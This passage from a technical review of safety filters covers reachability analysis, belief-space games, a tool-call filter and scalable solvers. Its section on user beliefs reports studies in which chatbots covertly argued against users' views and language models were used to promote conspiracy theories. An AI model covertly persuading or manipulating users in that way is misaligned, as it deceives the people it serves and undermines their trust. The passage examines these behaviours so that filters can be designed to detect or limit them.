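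The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything that affects what a call will do. If two histories with the same facts could have outcome probabilities that differ by half a percentage point, the certified risk over ten calls would rise by up to 5 points, the whole budget in this test. When the researchers deliberately left out the confirmation fact, a statistical test on the logs detected the problem, but they stress that such a test can never show that a list of facts is complete.

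The confirmation is the only part of this state that reflects a person, and the state doesn't record whether anyone understood what they were confirming. In the test, the agent has a 50% chance of obtaining confirmation each time it reads a file.

The claim that the certificate covers every model also might not hold once a real user is added. Baheri and Wei assume that the environment responds to a call the same way regardless of which model makes it. That is reasonable for a file system, but a person might give confirmation more readily to a more persuasive model.

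### Constraints in ordinary language

A designer has to choose the failure set of these filters before training or computing them. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained filters for a simulated robot arm that accept a constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box". A vision-language model condenses the text, two camera views and the arm's position into 2,048 numbers. The filter estimates the safety value from these numbers, so the same scene can be safe under one constraint and unsafe under another.

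They compared the filter with an unfiltered controller that ignored the constraint, using 50 scenes per task:

| Task | Obeyed the constraint, no filter | Obeyed, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block without hitting named objects | 24% | 54% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe a table without hitting named objects | 16% | 28% | 62% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks in a set order | 0% | 80% | 0% | 52% |
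| Stack four blocks in a set order | 0% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

(For wiping, success is the average share of the dirt removed.)

The filter responds to the constraint's wording. In a version of the first task where the controller steered the arm straight at an object, the arm hit the object 26% of the time when the constraint named it and 74% when it didn't. When the objects were not in the training data, the arm hit the named object 52% of the time. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter offers no guarantees, and it handles only the types of constraint it was trained on.

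The researchers also defined failures during training without language, calculating the margin from object positions in the simulator because models that judge images were too unreliable. They tested eleven of these models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the violations, and two models recognised no violations.

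This is a problem for the common-sense approach that Bajcsy and Fisac suggest, because an AI that often can't tell from an image whether a robot has disturbed an object is unlikely to judge reliably whether a conversation has harmed somebody.

### What a belief coordinate would have to measure

The harms in these experiments were crashes, overspending, irreversible file operations, collisions with objects and blocks stacked in the wrong order. None of the failure sets included a user's beliefs, although the 2024 formalism allows it. A designer who wanted to include them might start with a margin like this:

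$$g = L - |b - b_0|$$

Here $b$ is how strongly the user supports some view, $b_0$ is how strongly they would have supported it without the AI, and $L$ is the largest change the designer permits.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured changes of this kind. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

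The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

If $L$ were 5 points, the average user in the covert conversations would stay well inside the safe set, and the average user in the open conversation would be far outside it. Yet many people would object more to a chatbot that secretly argued with them for eight weeks than to one that argued openly. To reflect this, the failure set would need another coordinate for whether the user knows what the AI is trying to do.

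The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so its arguments may have had little effect because users encountered fewer of them. Secrecy may not be the reason, since *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its influence.

Like the baseline for a robot's influence, $b_0$ is hard to obtain. Velez and colleagues could estimate it from a comparison group, but a filter supervises one user at a time. A simple comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an opinion shift of 0.034 standard deviations.

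The value function would also have to predict how beliefs change after a conversation ends. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the initial effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 8 points would remain, still above a 5-point limit.

Tracking beliefs alone could miss some influence on what people do. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversations changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economics largely the same.

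A limit on how much an agent can change a user's beliefs, like a limit on a robot's influence, would treat helpful and harmful changes alike. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 people. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theories. For a factual claim, a designer could instead define failure as moving the user further from the truth, but this definition doesn't work for an opinion about economic policy.

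Costello and colleagues also tried a simpler constraint. When they told a model to provide only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. This constraint restricts what the AI says and doesn't require estimating what the user believes. But a chatbot could state only accurate facts and still covertly argue for one side of an economic policy.

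## What the cases share and how fast the methods have grown

The table compares the nine cases. The racing and cycling studies have separate rows, as do the text guardrail and the tool-call filter. "Physical" covers every coordinate that isn't a belief, and the belief counts include redundant probabilities where the researchers count them.

| Case | Year | Hidden state | Physical | Belief | Solver | Guarantee | Real people |
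|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traffic rules (RSS) | 2017 | None | 3 for car-following | 0 | Formula | Proof, if others keep to the limits | No |
| Quadcopter and walker | 2018 | Goal, model confidence | 2 (person), 6 (quadcopter) | About 10 values of β | Bayesian forecast, grid for flight errors | Approximate risk limit | Yes |
| Walker with two goals | 2019 | Goal | 2 | 1 | Grid | Covers all paths the threshold allows | Yes, in a demonstration |
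| Roundabout | 2021 | Role, model confidence | 5 | 6 combinations, outside the state | Grid | Proof, if the control bound never widens | Recorded drivers |
| Deceptive pedestrian, intersection | 2023 | Type, goal or predicted path | 4, 7 or 8 | 1, 11 or 192 | Grid for the smallest, learned for the rest | Proof for the smallest, if the inference hypothesis holds | One recorded driver |
| Two arms at a table | 2024 | Object the person will take | 24 | 15 | Learned | None | No |
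| Certified pedestrian filter | 2026 | Type, goal | 7 | 11 | Learned, then 20,000 test runs | Statistical, for one adversary | No |
| Racing assistant | 2025 | None | 133 inputs | 0 | Learned | None | 83 drivers |
| Passing cyclist | 2026 | Reaction to the car | 3 | 0 | Grid, learned planner | None | Recorded encounters |
| Text guardrail (ReGuard) | 2025 | None in the main test | 3, described in text | 0 | Learned | None | No |
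| Tool-call filter | 2026 | None | 4 yes-or-no facts | 0 | Exact calculation over 16 states | Statistical, if the facts are complete | No |

The quadcopter, walker and racing studies had live participants, but none of them solves a game over the robot's motion and belief together. The studies that do solve such a game have used simulated people, apart from the replay of one recorded driver, so they provide little evidence about how often real people do something the robot has ruled out.

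### Beliefs matter only through the control bound

In all the belief-space robot studies, the failure set contains only physical states. The belief affects the Isaacs equation in just one place, the control bound. If a designer replaces that bound with a fixed set $H$, the equation becomes

$$V(x,b) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{a \in A}\ \min_{h \in H}\ V\big(f(x,a,h),\,b'\big) \Big\}$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief. Neither the margin $g$ nor the physics $f$ depends on $b$, so the ordinary physical value function solves this equation. The designer could delete every belief coordinate without changing the safe set.

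These filters therefore use beliefs only to predict motion. Hu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their method could be extended to detect manipulation by language models. Such a filter would need a failure set and coordinates for what the user believes, like those *Human-AI Safety* proposes.

The designers also chose the list of hidden states in advance: two goals, two types of road user, nine destinations or two driving roles. The neural predictor at the intersection generates new hypotheses at every step, but always 64 of them. An appendix to the Deception Game compares seven methods for safe planning under uncertainty and lists only one as able to handle a continuous range of hypotheses. Willingness to yield varies continuously, so a short list can only approximate it.

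### Three meanings of scaling

Claims that these methods scale can refer to three different quantities:

- *Input size* is how many numbers a network accepts.
- *Effective dimension* is how many independent quantities affect what is safe.
- *Guaranteed size* is the size of the largest problem for which somebody has proved safety or bounded the failure rate.

Input size has grown fastest. It reached 200 numbers in 2023 with the intersection case, and ReGuard takes about 379,000, although the car it steers has only three coordinates.

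The size of the problems that can be solved with a safety guarantee has grown much more slowly. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) put the limit for ordinary grid methods at about five dimensions, and Hu put it at seven in 2026. In 2023, Hu and colleagues used a grid to solve a five-dimensional game that includes a belief. Hu's statistical certificate extended the guarantee to 18 dimensions in 2026.

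That certificate covers the same road crossing that Hu and colleagues introduced three years earlier. The 2026 work derived a bound from failure counts but did not address a larger problem. The 200-dimensional intersection still has no published failure rate.

Hu's counting formula could also apply to the intersection, but each test run would have to start from a realistic traffic history, because the neural predictor relies on one. The simulated driver would also have to respond realistically to the car. The main obstacle to a useful certificate is therefore the quality of the simulation.

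The comparison in the Deception Game's appendix shows how easily people can confuse these meanings. Of the seven methods, it lists only the Deception Game as having both a recursive safety guarantee and the ability to scale beyond ten dimensions. But the guarantee holds only for the exact five-dimensional solution, not for the larger learned policies that provide the scaling.

### Forty dimensions that separate into 39 small problems

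A problem with many coordinates can still be simple. Researchers often test large solvers on a *publisher-subscriber system*, in which one number (the publisher) changes on its own and influences many others (the subscribers). The controller adjusts each subscriber separately to bring the whole system to a target, and no adversary opposes it.

The 40-dimensional version has 39 subscribers. *Contract2Reach* (2026) explains that once the publisher's path is fixed, the subscribers become 39 independent systems with one coordinate each. At 50 points per axis, a grid for the whole problem would need about 10^68 points, while 39 separate grids would need 1,950 in total. This structure also gives researchers a correct answer to check their solvers against.

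*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) reports training a neural solver on this system in about 3 hours, roughly as long as for a 13-dimensional quadrotor. The solver recovered 97% of the true reachable set, compared with 38% for DeepReach, an earlier neural method. The researchers conclude that the computation required depends mainly on a problem's complexity rather than its number of dimensions. Belief-space games could therefore be solvable despite their many dimensions, but the benchmark doesn't show that they are simple enough, because its subscribers don't affect one another.

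Models of some real robots also separate into parts. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) splits a ten-dimensional quadcopter model into two four-dimensional problems and one two-dimensional problem. At 50 points per axis, this reduces the grid from about 10^17 points to 12.5 million. The result remains exact only if the parts are independent or form self-contained subsystems.

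A belief is harder to separate because it changes with the person's movements and limits which movements the robot expects next. It therefore has to stay in the same subproblem as the person's position, which the collision margin links to the car's position.

But a long list of probabilities can contain only a few independent numbers. Suppose, as in the Deception Game's model of road users, that each type's velocity follows a normal distribution around a fixed average $\mu_i$, and that all types have the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. After observing velocities $h_1$ to $h_n$, Bayes' rule gives

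$$\ln\frac{b_n(i)}{b_n(j)} = \ln\frac{b_0(i)}{b_0(j)} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[(\mu_i-\mu_j)\cdot S - \frac{n}{2}\big(\lVert\mu_i\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_j\rVert^2\big)\right], \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$$

For a given starting belief, only $S$ and $n$ change during the encounter. $S$ has two components for a person moving on flat ground, so three numbers determine the belief, however many types are on the list. A game with nine such types could use three belief coordinates instead of eight.

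The nine destinations in the road crossing can't be reduced exactly to three numbers, because the direction to each one changes as the person moves. The direction to a distant destination changes slowly, so three numbers might still be a good approximation. No published study appears to have tested this.

### General-purpose solvers in late 2026

Three solvers from 2026 show how far the underlying computation has advanced, but none has been tested on a problem with a hidden human state.

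Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a value function $V$ in short time windows, starting at the end of an encounter and finishing each window before moving to the one before it. To find the best actions, the program compares the values of $V$ that result from the highest and lowest setting of each control. This avoids calculating the slope of $V$, which networks often get wrong near sharp boundaries.

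They compared their solver with reinforcement learning on three main problems:

| Problem | Dimensions | Measure | Feng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher-subscriber | 80 | Mean squared error in V | 0.023 | 5.886 |
| Quadrotor at a gate | 13 | States certified safe | 3.65% | None |
| Two cars at a narrow passage | 10 | Success rate | 99.7% | 3.5% |

(The certified share is small for the quadrotor partly because most random starting states lead to failure whatever it does. The certificate allows a failure rate of up to 1%.)

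ISAACS was the reinforcement-learning method used for the first two problems, and it also trained the policies for the deceptive pedestrian and the two arms. Its poor results here suggest that a better solver could improve those policies too. But neither problem had an adversary, and ISAACS was designed for games.

Feng and colleagues also trained a filter for a small racing car. The filter's input is a 128 × 128 image of the surrounding track plus five other numbers, for a total of 16,389. On any one track, however, seven numbers describe the car: its position (two numbers), heading, speed, turning rate, sideways slip and steering angle. The program draws the image from a map and some of these numbers, so most of the input describes the shape of the track.

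In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds each, the car with the filter had no collisions on the training tracks or on new ones. Without the filter, it collided in 56% and 48% of trials, respectively. Fifty trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. A physical car with the filter then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, while the unfiltered car had three collisions on its first lap. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car's position, and a laptop did the computing.

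One of the smaller tests includes a simulated human, but only as an adversary with a fixed speed and no goal or type to infer. In 20,000 runs, the solver wrongly classified 206 starting states as safe. OptimizedDP, the grid program that Hu and colleagues used for their five-dimensional game, made this mistake 1,569 times. Feng and colleagues attribute the grid's errors to sharp changes in the value function. Even a grid solution is accurate only if its points are close enough together.

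A second solver tries to make its mistakes on the cautious side. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, build the value function so that it can never exceed the current margin:

$$V(\tau,x) = g(x) - \tau\,\mathrm{softplus}\big(N(\tau,x)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the time remaining, $N$ is the network's output, and the softplus function is always positive. Training then pushes the remaining error below zero by a margin $\epsilon$. If training met this target exactly, the result would never overestimate safety and would underestimate the true value by at most $\epsilon\tau$.

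In a six-dimensional game between two aircraft, this solver classified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach. With three vehicles and nine dimensions, it reduced collisions to 4.2%, compared with 12.6% for DeepReach and 15.5% with no filter. On a 13-dimensional quadrotor, the collision rates were 5.2%, 8.1% and 8.5%, respectively. The starting states in the last two tests had not been checked for safety, so some collisions may have been unavoidable.

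A trained network never reaches its target exactly, so Givens and colleagues estimate its errors from 200,000 samples, and they don't consider the result a formal certificate. The margin $\epsilon$ can also compensate for small errors about the other agent. When they made the pursuing aircraft faster than the model assumed and the other aircraft slower, collisions increased little until the mismatch roughly equalled $\epsilon$. The largest margin they tested was 0.10, which corresponds to a 10% error in speed. This is much smaller than the error of a car that mistakes a Segway rider for a pedestrian, which underestimates the rider's top speed by a factor of four.

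Weekly and Bayen keep the grid but solve games on it faster by using a graphics processor. On a workstation, their program solves a three-dimensional game 112 times per second with 51 points per axis, and a four-dimensional game 61 times per second with 31 points per axis. The four-dimensional game takes 0.22 seconds with 51 points per axis. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer small enough to put on a robot, it solves the three-dimensional game 66 times per second with 41 points per axis, and the four-dimensional game 19 times per second with 31.

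Three dimensions are just enough to represent the position and belief of the walker with two goals. Weekly and Bayen suggest that a car could keep recomputing its unsafe set as its estimate of another vehicle's worst behaviour changes, though they didn't try it. The roundabout filter could do this instead of using precomputed sets, once the solver could handle five dimensions. But the filter would still be vulnerable to a yielding driver who speeds up if each new solution assumed that the control bound would never widen.

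Adding beliefs to these solvers would require changes to the methods as well as extra coordinates. Feng and colleagues assume that doubling a change in a control doubles its effect on the next state. This holds for the log-odds in the equation above but not for probabilities updated by Bayes' rule. Their solver also normally considers only extreme actions, whereas a deceptive pedestrian may prefer one in between, such as the ambiguous speed of −2 in the road crossing. Feng and colleagues prove that rapid switching between extremes can approximate a moderate action as time steps shrink, but a person can exploit this only if the robot's belief changes little at each step.

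Wang and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning for systems without known equations. A neural predictor of human behaviour is one such system, so the most realistic beliefs may be the hardest to combine with the newer solvers.

### How few coordinates are enough?

A worst-case filter can keep a robot safe without any belief coordinates. Adding them lets the robot be less cautious without becoming less safe, so whether a few are enough depends on how much caution people will accept.

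The five-dimensional road crossing gives one measure of this trade-off. As long as the inference hypothesis held, a single belief coordinate eliminated about 87% of the extra time that the worst-case policy took compared with the optimistic one, without causing any failures. But the simulated person could only be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, so one number could represent everything the car could learn about their type.

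Model confidence, $\beta$, is stronger evidence that a few numbers can be enough, because it helped with behaviour that nobody had listed, such as walking around spilled coffee or driving while distracted. But when the listed explanations fit poorly, $\beta$ can only make the robot more cautious. With distracted drivers at the roundabout, this one number kept the car safe but did not make it more efficient than a worst-case filter would.

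The Deception Game uses 11 belief coordinates in the road crossing, but none represents the possibility that every listed hypothesis is wrong. Its failure rate rose sharply when the adversary could take actions the car had ruled out. Adding coordinates therefore may not help if they only divide up the same list of hypotheses.

A designer could add a "none of the above" type that can take any physically possible action. This would add one coordinate, but the filter would still ignore the new type whenever its probability fell below the threshold, and an adversary could behave normally until that happened. No published paper on belief-space games appears to have tested this idea.

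The closest research on how much information a filter needs concerns *latent* safety filters, which replace the physical state with a representation that a network learns from observations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tests one on a car with three coordinates, for which a grid gives an accurate answer. It also applies the same learning method to a filter that receives the true state, so any extra errors in the latent filter can be attributed to the learned representation. *AnySafe* (2025) reports that the two kinds of filter perform comparably in a similar test. It also finds that the latent filter works better with the original learned state than with a version projected to highlight failures.

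A representation can also leave out something important without any obvious sign. If a network's summary of a street omits a pedestrian, the network might still predict its own next summary perfectly, so a test of prediction error would miss the omission. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) makes the general point that a margin for model error protects only against dangers that the representation captures.

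If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same representation, a safety filter must either forbid a safe action or allow a dangerous one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure how cautious this makes a filter, using recorded transitions labelled for safety. It compares three designs that add the safety labels at different stages of training.

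A belief over a fixed list of hypotheses can lose information in the same way, as when the car has no hypothesis for somebody looking for dropped keys. To learn how many coordinates are enough, researchers could give safety filters lists of different lengths, test them with the same people, and compare how often the filters intervene at the same failure rate. No published study appears to have done this.
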